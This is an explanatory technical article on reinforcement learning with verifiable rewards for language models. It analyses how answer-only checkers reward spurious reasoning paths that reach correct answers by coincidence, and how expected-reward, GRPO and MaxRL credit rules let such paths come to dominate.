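# Which reasoning path gets reinforced when many paths reach the same correct answer

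## One checked answer, many derivations

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on questions whose answers a program can check. The model writes out a solution, the program compares its final answer with the correct one, and training makes the solutions that passed more likely. No part of the procedure checks the intermediate steps. Many different derivations can reach the same answer, some of them by coincidence, so the check does not determine which derivation the model comes to favour.

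The problem is older than RLVR. In the 2010s, researchers in semantic parsing, the field that translates ordinary sentences into small executable programs, often had questions and answers to train on but no example programs. They found that wrong programs return right answers surprisingly often. Large language models now have the same problem. According to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of answer checkers and their errors, the name RLVR came from Tülu 3, a training recipe published in 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek popularized the method with its R1 model in 2025, and most open reasoning models now rely on it.

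### From question to verdict

A question x has a known answer y, and the model's complete derivation is called a *path*, written z. It can be a program, an equation or a chain of thought, which is the step-by-step working a language model writes before its answer. A fixed rule f turns the path into an answer. *A Discrete Hard EM Approach for Weakly Supervised Question Answering* (Min, Chen and colleagues, 2019) sets out the problem this way, with f evaluating z if it is an equation and running z if it is a database query.

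The rule for rewarding a chain of thought can be very crude. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on training language models, gives the example of a model that adds up the primes below 20 and puts its result, 77, in a box at the end. A short text-matching pattern extracts the 77, and the reward is 1 because the stored answer is also 77. The pattern would extract the same 77 even if the reasoning before the box were nonsense.

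A path is *accepted* if the checker marks its final answer correct, whatever the reasoning. A *sound* path is an accepted path whose steps justify the answer to the question asked. A *spurious* path is an accepted path whose reasoning is wrong or irrelevant, so its answer is right by coincidence, recall or guessing. The *pass rate*, p, is the probability that a path sampled from the model is accepted on a given question. *F-GRPO* (2026) defines the same quantity as the probability that a complete response is correct.

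Checkers make mistakes, such as rejecting "0.5" when the stored answer is "1/2". Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewrites that were mathematically identical to the stored answer. A spurious path, by contrast, reaches the right answer through flawed steps, and the checker matches that answer correctly. Gupta and Joshi point out that whether rewarding such a path counts as an error depends on what the designer wanted the reward to measure. If the aim was valid reasoning, it is a false positive.

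### Three coincidences

Min and colleagues discuss a question about a report of an American football game, which asks how many yards longer Rob Bironas's longest field goal was than John Carney's only one. Bironas's longest was 40 yards and Carney's was 36, so the sound equation is 40 − 36 = 4. But subtracting one of Bironas's 37-yard kicks from a 41-yard touchdown pass also gives 4. So does 10 − 6, where the 10 comes from another touchdown pass and the 6 presumably from a team's win-loss record. Although Min and colleagues allowed only equations with two numbers and one operation, the numerical questions in this dataset had a mean of 8.2 accepted equations and a median of 3.

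Programs have more ways to reach the correct answer by accident. In *From Language to Programs*, Guu, Pasupat and colleagues (2017) trained a model on instructions for rearranging a small scene, such as one telling the man in the yellow hat to move to the left of the woman in blue. A sound program finds the person in the yellow hat and the person in the blue shirt, then moves the first to the left of the second. A spurious program moves whoever is wearing a red shirt to position 1. In this scene, the man in the yellow hat is wearing a red shirt and position 1 is to the woman's left, so both programs produce the same final state. The training data record only that state, not the program that should produce it. Guu and colleagues found an average of at least 1,600 programs per training example that produced the correct final state, almost none of which captured the meaning of the instructions.

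The third coincidence is a well-known classroom example, which *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) uses to illustrate one kind of unsound solution that language models produce. Striking out the 6 on the top and bottom of 16/64 leaves 1/4, which is correct. This trick works on exactly four of the 720 fractions of the same shape (two digits over two digits, the last digit on top matching the first digit below, no zeros, not all digits alike): 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98. On 26/64, it gives 2/4, but the correct value is 13/32.

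A wrong derivation is more likely to reach the correct answer by coincidence when there are fewer plausible answers. *Compositional Semantic Parsing on Semi-Structured Tables* (2015) observes that if the answer to a question about a table is 2, a program can reach it by counting the rows that share some random property. Coincidences are even easier in multiple-choice questions. In a physics question reproduced in *ContextRL* (2026), a model concludes from a picture of two magnets with their south poles facing that they attract each other, but still chooses the right option.

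Several sound paths can also lead to the same answer. In *Inferring Logical Forms From Denotations*, Pasupat and Liang (2016) show a table of an athlete's results and ask where the last first-place finish occurred. The answer is Thailand, in 2007. They list five programs that return this answer. Three work it out in different but legitimate ways. The fourth picks the row with the largest finishing time, and the fifth subtracts one from the year in the last row, 2008, and reads off the venue for 2007.

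Changing the table separates spurious programs from sound ones, because only the spurious ones will eventually give a wrong answer. Written reasoning is harder to sort. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* counts as unsound a solution that finds x = −5 when x is really 5, but still reaches the correct answer because the question asks for the absolute value. It also counts one that divides by x without checking that x is not zero, though the omission doesn't affect the answer. The first is clearly an error, but some readers would call the second a small gap in a sound solution. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) allowed for such cases when grading proofs, with a score of 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound overall logic with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 for a fatal flaw. Any figure for how often models reason spuriously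 depends on where the graders drew the line between a small gap and unsound reasoning.

### What a training step changes

Ask a language model the same question a thousand times, with random sampling switched on, and different derivations come out, some often and some rarely. The model's *probability distribution over paths* is the list of how likely each one is. It builds up token by token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Given the question and everything written so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a whole path is the product of these:

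P(z | x) = P(token 1 | x) × P(token 2 | x, token 1) × P(token 3 | x, tokens 1 and 2) × …

In practice, people work with the logarithm of this product because it turns the product into a sum. A path's log-probability rises exactly when its probability does.

The model's parameters, which number in the billions in a large model, determine all of these probabilities. A *gradient step* adjusts all the parameters slightly at once. For any path, calculus gives the direction of change that raises its log-probability fastest. As Lambert explains, training multiplies that direction by a score for how good the path was, then moves the parameters a short way along the result. The path becomes more likely if the score is positive and less likely if it is negative. Since the probabilities of all paths on a question must add up to one, any increase for one path reduces the total for the others by the same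 amount. The model also uses the same parameters for every question, so a step taken to improve one answer changes what it writes elsewhere.

When several paths are accepted, each has a *credit weight*, q, which is the share of the update that raises that path's probability. Training rules such as expected reward, marginal likelihood and hard EM set these weights differently.

RLVR usually samples its reasoning paths from the current model. This is called *on-policy sampling*, where the "policy" is the distribution that the model samples from. Lambert summarizes the procedure as a loop that samples several answers to each of many questions, takes gradient steps towards the correct ones, and then repeats the same questions, sometimes hundreds or thousands of times. Training doesn't directly reinforce a path that the model never samples, however good that path is.

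A lot depends on where training starts. A *base model* has learned to predict text and has had no further tuning. DeepSeek's R1-Zero is the clearest example of starting from one. *Lecture 5*, a companion to Lambert's book, recounts that the company ran reinforcement learning directly on a base model without first showing it worked solutions. Lambert describes RLVR as taking behaviours that worked only occasionally in the base model and making them robust. A behaviour "worked" if it ended in the right answer, so a lucky shortcut counts as well as a careful method.

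### Why the path matters when the answer is right

A spurious path gives the correct answer to the question it was rewarded on but can fail on later ones. A model rewarded for the red-shirt program learns, as Guu and colleagues put it, to map "man in the yellow hat" onto a red shirt, and it will move the wrong person once the man changes his shirt. If the athlete's 2008 relay in China had taken three seconds longer, the program that looks for the largest time would have answered China, although the athlete's last first-place finish would still have been in Thailand. Pasupat and Liang treat a program as spurious if it eventually gives a wrong answer when the data change.

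Lambert reports that the gains from RLVR on training questions carry over to questions the models have never seen, and even to some new domains. A model that had learned only coincidences could not do that, so RLVR must often reinforce sound paths, or at least paths that work more often than luck would allow. We still need to explain when it does this and when it doesn't.

Spurious reasoning can also mislead the person who reads it. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 participants one AI judgement each on a moral scenario, along with its reasoning. In some versions, the researchers removed a necessary step, inserted a contradiction or made up a detail. Participants reported an error in 69% of the chains with a contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail, but in only 39% of those with a missing step. They also reported an error in 15.5% of the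 chains that had none, so even the 39% overstates how often they noticed the missing step. Their trust in the system correlated strongly with their agreement with its verdict (0.82). Moral questions have no answer key, and Park and colleagues chose them as a worst case. Readers may well be stricter with arithmetic they can redo.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found that people accepted more of an AI's answers as correct when they were shown reasoning traces or after-the-fact explanations. Of the answers that people accepted after reading a summary of the reasoning, 43.6% were wrong. The harm in that study came from wrong answers, but a spurious path to a right answer can also cause harm later if the reader copies the bad method or takes the right answer as a reason to trust the model on a harder problem.

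For some tasks, such as writing a mathematical proof, the derivation is the whole product. Shao and colleagues, who work at DeepSeek, call the final-answer reward an unreliable proxy for correct reasoning and report that models trained on it still frequently write invalid or self-contradictory proofs. This may be partly because proof problems often have no final answer to match and so are left out of such training. But Shao and colleagues also describe the mechanism at issue here, in which a model reaches the correct answer through flawed logic or lucky errors and receives the full reward.

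The cases above involve errors in the written derivation. A written derivation can also be sound but have played no part in how the model reached its answer. This is a failure of faithfulness, and showing it requires different evidence.

### Four paths on one question

To see how the paths compete, suppose a model answering the field-goal question always writes one of four equations. The probabilities in this example are invented.

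| Path | Equation | Answer | Kind | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ | 40 − 36 | 4 | sound | 0.02 |
| z₂ | 41 − 37 | 4 | spurious | 0.20 |
| z₃ | 10 − 6 | 4 | spurious | 0.08 |
| z₄ | 40 − 37 | 3 | wrong | 0.70 |

The wrong path, z₄, starts from the right kick but then subtracts another of Bironas's field goals instead of Carney's. The checker rejects z₄ and accepts the other three paths, so the pass rate is p = 0.02 + 0.20 + 0.08 = 0.30. On average, one in fifteen accepted samples is sound. The pass rate would rise to 1 if either z₁ or z₂ took over all the probability.

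Suppose the model writes 16 samples for this question. The chance that at least one is accepted is 1 − 0.70¹⁶, or 99.7%. The chance that z₁ is among the 16 is 1 − 0.98¹⁶, or about 28%. In the other 72% of batches, any path that earns a reward is spurious.

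## How expected reward and marginal likelihood divide the credit

The field-goal question has three accepted paths, and training can raise the probability of some more than others. The size of each increase depends on the quantity that training maximizes. Standard reinforcement learning maximizes the *expected reward*. With a reward of 1 for an accepted path and 0 for any other, this is the pass rate p, averaged over the questions. The main alternative maximizes the logarithm of p. Statisticians call p the *marginal likelihood* of the answer, because they treat the path as hidden and add up the probabilities of all the paths that lead to the known answer.

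For a single question, both objectives start from the same number, the pass rate. Guu and colleagues point out that they differ in how they combine questions. Expected reward adds the pass rates, while marginal likelihood adds their logarithms, which is equivalent to multiplying the pass rates.

### Two gradients in one form

Let R(z) be 1 if the checker accepts path z and 0 if it doesn't. The pass rate on question x is

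p = Σ R(z) × P(z | x),

where Σ means a sum over all possible paths. Write ∇ for the gradient, the direction of fastest increase. R(z) doesn't depend on the model's parameters, so only the probabilities change:

∇p = Σ R(z) × ∇P(z | x).

Calculus supplies a useful identity: the gradient of a logarithm is the gradient of the thing itself divided by the thing, so ∇log P = ∇P / P. Rearranged, this is ∇P = P × ∇log P. Substituting it gives the expected-reward gradient:

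∇p = Σ R(z) × P(z | x) × ∇log P(z | x).

The marginal-likelihood gradient needs one more step. The same identity applied to p gives ∇log p = ∇p / p, so

∇log p = Σ R(z) × [P(z | x) / p] × ∇log P(z | x).

Rejected paths drop out of both sums because R(z) is 0 for them. Both gradients therefore have the form that Guu and colleagues use:

Σ over accepted paths of q(z) × ∇log P(z | x).

Under expected reward, the credit weight q(z) of a correct path z is its probability, P(z | x). Under marginal likelihood, q(z) is P(z | x) divided by the pass rate p. This quotient is the probability that the model wrote z, given that its output passed the check. The marginal-likelihood weights for a question add up to 1, so each is a path's share of the credit. The expected-reward weights add up to p, so dividing them by p gives the same shares.

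Under either rule, dividing one accepted path's weight by another's on the same question cancels p. The ratio is the model's current probability of writing the first path divided by its probability of writing the second. The weights don't depend on whether a path is sound. Guu and colleagues consider a spurious program that is 100 times as likely as the correct one. About 99% of the weight goes to the spurious program, although both programs earn the same reward.

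### The four paths under both rules

For the field-goal question, with its pass rate of 0.30, the weights are:

| Path | Kind | q under expected reward | q under marginal likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁: 40 − 36 | sound | 0.02 | 0.067 |
| z₂: 41 − 37 | spurious | 0.20 | 0.667 |
| z₃: 10 − 6 | spurious | 0.08 | 0.267 |
| z₄: 40 − 37 | wrong | 0 | 0 |

Both columns are in the ratio 1 : 10 : 4. The second is the first multiplied by 1/0.30, or about 3.3.

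The simplest model for showing how a step changes the probabilities has one adjustable score, a *logit*, for each path. A path's probability is the exponential of its logit divided by the sum of the exponentials of all four. The expected-reward gradient for a path's logit is P(z) × (1 − p) if the path is accepted and −P(z) × p if it is rejected. A step of size 1 therefore raises the logit of z₁ by 0.014, z₂ by 0.14 and z₃ by 0.056, and lowers that of z₄ by 0.21. The changes for marginal likelihood are these four values divided by 0.30.

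| | Before | After an expected-reward step | After a marginal-likelihood step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 30.0% | 37.1% | 55.7% |
| Probability of z₁ (sound) | 2.0% | 2.2% | 2.7% |
| Probability of z₂ (spurious) | 20.0% | 25.5% | 40.7% |
| Probability of z₃ (spurious) | 8.0% | 9.4% | 12.3% |
| Probability of z₄ (wrong) | 70.0% | 62.9% | 44.3% |
| z₁ as a share of accepted probability | 6.7% | 6.1% | 4.8% |

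The sound path becomes more likely in absolute terms but less likely relative to z₂. Marginal likelihood looks worse here only because its step was larger. With very small steps, the two rules move the model along the same curve, because their gradients have the same direction at every point. When the pass rate reaches 50%, the sound path's share is 5.1% under either rule, though expected reward takes about two and a half times as much training to get there.

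Even the small absolute gain depends on giving each path its own logit. Language models write one token at a time, and the sound path z₁ starts with 40, as does the common mistake z₄. Suppose instead that the model chooses the first number and then the second, with separate logits for each choice. Starting with 40 usually leads to the wrong answer, so training makes that start less likely, which also lowers the probability of z₁. One expected-reward step of size 1 lowers it from 2.0% to 1.9%, and one marginal-likelihood step lowers it from 2.0% to 1.5%.

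The drift towards z₂ arises during training, before either objective reaches its maximum, since neither favours one accepted path over another there. On a single question, both are maximised when the accepted paths hold all the probability, however it is divided among them. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) makes a similar point about training with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The optimal model under that penalty multiplies the probability of every accepted path by the same factor, so z₁ would keep its 6.7% share, and any drift would have to arise before training reaches that optimum.

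### How much each question counts

The difference between the rules matters when there is more than one question. Each rule's gradient on a question is ∇p multiplied by a *question weight*, w(p), which depends only on that question's pass rate, p. The weight is 1 for expected reward and 1/p for marginal likelihood.

GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the algorithm used in much of RLVR, has its own question weight. It subtracts the average reward of a question's samples from each reward and divides the result by their standard deviation. For a reward that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). Subtracting the average doesn't change the expected gradient, because probabilities add up to one and ∇log P therefore averages to zero over all the paths the model might write. The division does change it, and with many samples GRPO's question weight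 is 1/√(p(1 − p)).

| Pass rate | Expected reward | GRPO | Marginal likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 10.1 | 100 |
| 30% | 1 | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 90% | 1 | 3.3 | 1.1 |
| 99% | 1 | 10.1 | 1.01 |

GRPO gives extra weight to both very hard and very easy questions, as *CurveRL* (2026) also notes. Its updates on easy questions can still be small, because ∇p shrinks as p approaches 0 or 1. If a single logit controls whether the model passes, ∇p is p(1 − p). The size of the update is then p(1 − p) for expected reward, √(p(1 − p)) for GRPO and 1 − p for marginal likelihood. The first two peak at a pass rate of 50%, and the third is largest on the hardest questions.

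The total credit for each question, found by adding up the credit weights, follows the same pattern. If one question has a pass rate of 30% and another has 1%, the first gets 30 times as much credit as the second under expected reward and about 6.5 times as much under GRPO. Under marginal likelihood, the two get equal amounts.

All of these rules change which questions the model learns from, but they don't directly change which accepted path the model comes to favor on a question, because w(p) multiplies the credit of every accepted path on that question by the same factor.

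### Approximating the logarithm with samples

A language model can write far too many paths to sum over, so training has to estimate these gradients from samples. For expected reward, a standard algorithm is REINFORCE, from 1992, which draws N samples, adds up ∇log P for the accepted ones and divides by N. If the model writes one accepted path ten times as often as another, that path appears in the sum ten times as often, which produces the proportional credit weights.

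Dividing by p as well is harder, because nobody knows p. Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, propose a method called MaxRL that gets round this. It relies on *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k independent samples is accepted, which equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. The logarithm has a standard expansion in powers of the failure rate:

log p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …].

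Each power (1 − p)^k is the probability that all k samples fail, or 1 minus pass@k. Taking gradients therefore gives

∇log p = ∇pass@1 + ½ ∇pass@2 + ⅓ ∇pass@3 + …

The first term, ∇pass@1, is the expected-reward gradient, so Tajwar and colleagues conclude that ordinary reinforcement learning is a first-order approximation to maximum likelihood. The gradient of pass@k is k(1 − p)^(k−1) × ∇p. The k in front cancels the 1/k, so the question weights form the geometric series 1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + …, which adds up to 1/p. For the field-goal question, the series is 1 + 0.7 + 0.49 + … = 3.33, and its first 16 terms add up to 3.32. Hard questions need many more terms. At a pass rate of 1%, the full series adds up to 100, but the first 16 terms add up to only 14.9.

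The estimator itself is much simpler than the series. MaxRL adds up ∇log P for the accepted samples, as REINFORCE does, but divides by K, the number of accepted samples, instead of N. If K is 0, it makes no update. Tajwar and colleagues prove that, on average, this gives exactly the first N terms of the series. The proof is short:

1. If at least one sample is accepted, the accepted samples are independent draws from the model's accepted paths.
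2. Their average ∇log P therefore has expected value ∇log p, since the marginal-likelihood gradient is just the average over accepted paths.
3. The chance of getting at least one accepted sample is 1 − (1 − p)^N, and otherwise the update is zero.
4. The expected update is therefore ∇p × [1 − (1 − p)^N] / p, and that fraction is the sum of the first N terms of the geometric series.

Drawing more samples thus reduces the noise in REINFORCE's estimate of the same objective, while in MaxRL it also moves the objective itself closer to the logarithm. The version that Tajwar and colleagues run subtracts the average of ∇log P over all N samples to reduce noise, and skips questions with no accepted samples. This leaves N − 1 terms of the series instead of N.

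Suppose 5 of 16 samples on the field-goal question are accepted, four of them z₂ and one z₁. After subtracting the average reward, the expected-reward rule multiplies each accepted sample's ∇log P by 0.69 and each rejected one's by −0.31. GRPO uses 1.48 and −0.67, and MaxRL uses 2.2 and −1. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) gives the general MaxRL formula as (1 − p)/p for successes and −1 for failures, where p is the fraction of the group accepted. Under all three rules, the z₁ sample gets the same multiplier as each z₂ sample, so z₂, which appears four times, gets four times the total weight.

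### What MaxRL gained

Tajwar and colleagues first tested MaxRL on image classification, where they could also train with exact maximum likelihood. They trained a standard image network from scratch on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, so the network's initial pass rate was about 0.1%. REINFORCE barely improved. GRPO improved but stayed behind exact maximum likelihood, which MaxRL roughly matched with 1,024 or more samples per picture. *SoftmaxGRPO* (2026) reports the same pattern for REINFORCE and GRPO, and its own likelihood-style method tracked the exact version. Each picture has only one accepted output, its correct label, so there is no credit to divide among accepted paths, and the gains must come from the question weights.

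Their other experiments were on tasks where the model writes out a longer solution. They trained a model of about 3 million parameters on a million mazes, and a 360-million-parameter language model for 50 passes over GSM8K, a set of school word problems. They also trained Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems, with 16 samples per problem. The table gives results in per cent. The last two rows are for the 4-billion-parameter model's most common answer across thousands of attempts at each question.

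| Test | Measure | GRPO | MaxRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | pass@1 | 39.6 | 84.4 |
| Mazes | pass@256 | 43.0 | 94.3 |
| GSM8K | pass@1 | 29.3 | 33.2 |
| GSM8K | pass@1024 | 48.8 | 83.4 |
| BeyondAIME (competition problems) | most common answer | 7.0 | 14.0 |
| MATH-500 | most common answer | 72.4 | 74.0 |

On GSM8K, GRPO learned faster at first and peaked after about 10 passes over the data. MaxRL overtook it at around 30 passes and kept improving. GRPO pushed most questions towards a pass rate of either 0 or 1, while MaxRL kept the pass rates spread out. This is consistent with the question weights, since MaxRL gives hard questions a large weight as long as they produce any accepted samples.

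*ANCORA* (Yang, 2026) used MaxRL's division by the mean to train a model to write formally verified programs. In early exploratory runs, Yang saw no large or consistent difference in final performance between this and GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation. Those runs were not a controlled comparison, so they carry less weight than the experiments above, but they suggest that any gain from dividing by the mean may depend on the task.

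On any one question, pass@k depends only on p, so a model that always writes z₂ scores the same as one that divides its answers evenly among z₁, z₂ and z₃. Tajwar and colleagues describe the higher pass@k as a sign that MaxRL preserves diversity, but it is weaker evidence about the competition between paths than it sounds. The large gains at pass@1024 show that MaxRL left fewer questions with a pass rate near zero. They don't show how many different accepted paths the model kept on each question, or whether those paths were sound.

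A high k also makes it more likely that a model will reach a correct answer by chance. Tajwar and colleagues sampled 4,096 solutions to each of the 30 questions in the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. The 4-billion-parameter base model and its GRPO-trained version each got 23 questions right at least once. The MaxRL version got 27, including three that neither of the others solved. It produced 15 accepted solutions across those three questions. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would produce about four correct answers in 4,096 tries, or about 12 across three questions.

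Models don't guess all answers equally often, and the other two models answered none of these questions correctly in the same number of tries, so chance may not be the explanation. Tajwar and colleagues also found that the other two models assigned the 15 solutions very low probability, and they interpret this as a sign of new ability. But a derivation that reaches the right answer by luck can also have low probability, so telling the two apart would require reading the solutions.

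### Whether the logarithm is the right target

Before MaxRL, Davis and Recht (2025) showed in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that several popular algorithms each maximize an increasing function of the pass rate p, averaged over questions. For REINFORCE, the function is p itself. For an idealized version of GRPO with many samples, it is the arcsine of √p, up to a constant factor. For a form of rejection sampling that averages ∇log P over the samples that pass, it is close to log p. This rejection-sampling estimator is the same as MaxRL's basic estimator, before MaxRL subtracts a term to reduce noise.

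Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these functions to plain p. They point out that with a single question, every increasing function poses the same problem, because whatever raises one raises the others. With many questions, a sufficiently flexible model can reach a pass rate of 1 on all of them, which maximizes every function. They compare the choice to choosing between two standard loss functions for classification, where the better one depends on the task. They allow that the choice may affect how training proceeds, and this is the kind of advantage MaxRL has. Its experiments used limited training and models that were far from passing every question.

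They also object to the name, arguing that when many responses count as correct, maximizing log p is not maximum likelihood in any natural sense, because the data don't single out one response to predict. Tajwar and colleagues avoid this problem by treating the final answer as the data and the path as hidden, as Guu and colleagues did. The objection still applies to paths, because maximizing log p fits the model to the answer, and the data contain no path to fit it to.

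*RL2ML* (Zheng, 2026) connects the two objectives through an adjustable parameter γ. It weights each question by p raised to the power −γ, so γ = 0 gives expected reward, γ = 1 gives marginal likelihood, and larger values favour hard questions even more. Zheng derives an exactly unbiased estimator for a truncated version of each setting. If one sample out of 32 is accepted, the update is that sample's ∇log P multiplied by 1/32 at γ = 0, 1 at γ = 1 and 16.5 at γ = 2. Weighting one sample so heavily makes training noisy, and Zheng's formula shows that the noise grows with γ, fastest on questions with low pass rates. Using derivations and stylized curves, Zheng argues that the best γ depends on the evaluation measure and the noise, so marginal likelihood is a useful reference point but not always the best choice.

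Zheng also proves that, for any rule that sums ∇log P over the accepted samples and multiplies the total by a number that depends only on how many passed, the expected update is always ∇p times a per-question weight. So no choice of γ, or of any other function of the number of successes, can make the expected update favour a sound path over a spurious one on the same question.

Question weights can still affect the outcome indirectly, because the model uses the same parameters for every question. Suppose the field-goal question is paired with a harder one with a 2% pass rate, whose only accepted path uses the sound method of finding the two kicks the question names and subtracting. Across both questions, the sound method receives 12.5% of the credit under expected reward and 53% under marginal likelihood. If the harder question's only accepted path is spurious instead, the sound method's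 share is 6.3% under expected reward and 3.3% under marginal likelihood.

You can't tell from a low pass rate which of these cases applies. If a model cannot do a problem but gets the right number by luck once in 100 tries, marginal likelihood gives that problem a weight of 100, the same as for a problem that the model solves with sound reasoning once in 100 tries.

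## How an early lead grows, and attempts to even out the credit

On the field-goal question, the spurious path z₂ gets ten times as much credit as the sound path z₁ because the model generates it ten times as often. Each update increases this ratio by making z₂ more likely relative to z₁, so z₂ makes up more of the accepted samples in the next batch and gets a larger share of the credit. Guu and colleagues described this loop in 2017 as "the rich get richer, and the poor get poorer".

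### The size of each turn

Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, calculate how much the lead grows in one GRPO update. Suppose each path has its own logit and the model writes N samples. Every accepted sample raises its path's logit by the learning rate, η, times the advantage that all accepted samples share, A⁺. A path with probability P appears N × P times on average, so its logit rises by η × A⁺ × N × P. The logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities is the difference between their logits. For two accepted paths, therefore,

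expected change in log(P₁/P₂) = η × A⁺ × N × (P₁ − P₂).

This is positive whenever the first path is likelier, and it grows as the gap between them grows.

For expected reward with very small steps, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, give the exact rate on a single question as (P₁ − P₂) × (1 − p). At the start of the field-goal example, that is (0.20 − 0.02) × 0.70 = 0.126. The factor 1 − p slows the drift as the model masters the question, but nothing reverses it. Following the four paths along this curve gives:

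| Pass rate | Probability of z₁ (sound) | z₁ as a share of accepted probability | z₂ as a share of accepted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.0% | 6.7% | 67% |
| 50% | 2.6% | 5.1% | 72% |
| 90% | 2.0% | 2.2% | 86% |
| 99% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 95% |

The sound path's probability rises at first, peaks at about 2.7%, and then falls. If training continued forever, z₂'s probability would approach 100%.

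Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive the same kind of drift with exact gradients and perfect exploration, so it doesn't depend on bad luck in sampling. They conclude that more exploration only delays the collapse, because the objective itself multiplies each outcome's update by its current probability.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) finds this explanation incomplete. Every RLVR update has this sharpening effect, so it can't explain why only some updates help the model solve new problems. The paper attributes the collapse to overtraining: most updates in standard RLVR come too late to extend what the model can solve, but still concentrate its probability on fewer paths. Accuracy on held-out questions largely levelled off after the first few passes over the data,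 while success on the training questions kept rising. Late updates do similar damage in the field-goal example, where raising the pass rate from 90% to 99% cuts the sound path's share by about two thirds, as much as the whole climb from 30% to 90%. Stopping early would therefore protect rare paths, though it wouldn't put a sound one ahead.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that every path has its own logit, which isn't true in a language model. Lochab and colleagues treat each "path" as a cluster of solutions that use the same strategy. This makes it realistic to count repeated samples of a path, but a strategy has no logit of its own either. Li and colleagues split the change in a response's probability into a part that comes from its own question and a part that comes from all the other questions. The second part disappears only if each question has its own parameters.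 In their experiments with a small shared model, it could raise or lower the probability of a wrongly accepted answer. The log-ratio formula therefore describes one influence on the paths' probabilities and can't by itself predict which path will become the most likely.

It also describes an average over many batches. In any one batch, a path with a small probability P has about an N × P chance of appearing, so a path much rarer than 1/N is absent from most batches. It gets no direct credit from the batches it is absent from, and it loses probability as the sampled paths gain. With the eight samples per question that Lochab and colleagues used, z₁ would appear in 15% of batches at the start and in about 6% once the pass rate reached 99%.

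Lochab and colleagues call the collapse irreversible below this threshold. But the average update there isn't zero, because the rare batch that contains the path still raises its probability. The path goes for long stretches without any credit, however, and a training run of ordinary length may end before another batch contains it.

They tested the loop with a toy model that chose among 20 outputs, three of them correct, so that they could track every probability exactly. The three correct outputs started with probabilities in the ratio 4:2:1, 1.5:1.2:1 or 1:1:1. For each starting point, they ran GRPO five times for 300 steps. With either unequal start, the correct output that began with the highest probability came to dominate in all five runs. With the equal start, one output still came to dominate every time, but it was the first output in three runs and each of the other two in one run.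 Small chance differences in the early batches were enough to create a lead, which training then enlarged.

### Why a spurious path often starts ahead

In the older work on programs, length was one source of the early lead. A model that has learned nothing chooses each token roughly at random, so every extra token makes a program less likely. In Guu and colleagues' notation, the sound program for the man in the yellow hat has six tokens: yellow, hasHat, blue, hasShirt, leftOf, move. The spurious one has four: red, hasShirt, 1, move. With ten equally likely tokens at each step, the spurious program would have a probability of one in 10,000 and the sound one a probability of one in a million. Guu and colleagues observed gaps of this size in practice. They also point out that there are often thousands of spurious programs and only a few sound ones, so the search usually finds a spurious one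 first.

A short path need not start ahead, because a pretrained language model doesn't pick tokens at random. The paths it produces most often at first depend on the text it was trained on. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) examined checkers that wrongly accept responses showing a particular behaviour, such as using a certain word. The damage depended mainly on how often the model showed the behaviour before training and how well the behaviour matched what the reward should have measured. These checkers accepted wrong answers, but a spurious path to a right answer benefits from an early lead in the same way.

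### What a penalty for leaving the base model does

Many training recipes subtract a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its starting point. The usual measure of distance is the *KL divergence*, D = Σ P(z) × log[P(z)/P₀(z)], where P₀ is the base model's probability of a path. Training then maximizes p − λD, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

To find the best possible model under this rule, consider what happens if one path becomes slightly more likely. The objective changes at the rate

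R(z) − λ × log[P(z)/P₀(z)] − λ.

At the optimum, this rate must be the same for every path. If it weren't, moving a little probability from a path with a lower rate to one with a higher rate would improve the objective. The logarithm must therefore equal R(z)/λ plus a constant, which gives

P(z) = P₀(z) × e^(R(z)/λ) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Every accepted path has R(z) = 1, so the same factor multiplies all their probabilities, and they keep their base-model odds.

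In the field-goal example, λ = 0.33 gives an optimal pass rate of 90%. At that pass rate, the sound path has a probability of 6.0%, compared with 2.0% without the penalty. But z₂ has a probability of 60%, still ten times as high. The penalty keeps this ratio from growing but doesn't reduce it.

Training may also fail to reach this optimum. In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman (2026) trained a tiny model to write sequences of three digits, each 0, 1 or 2. The checker accepted a sequence if its first and last digits matched, which is true of nine of the 27 possible sequences. The model chose its last digit after seeing only the second one, so it could not represent the ideal distribution over the nine. With a weak penalty, it put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, whereas the ideal distribution would have given about 49% to the other six accepted sequences. With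 a still weaker penalty, it put at least 97% on 000 alone.

Real language models condition on all the text they have generated so far, so they don't have this limitation. Dymetman argues that they still cannot, in general, represent the ideal distribution, and that generating one memorized solution is much easier than keeping many in the right proportions. He predicts that large models will collapse but does not prove it. In the toy problem, even a model that could represent the ideal distribution collapsed when trained with exact gradients and a weak penalty.

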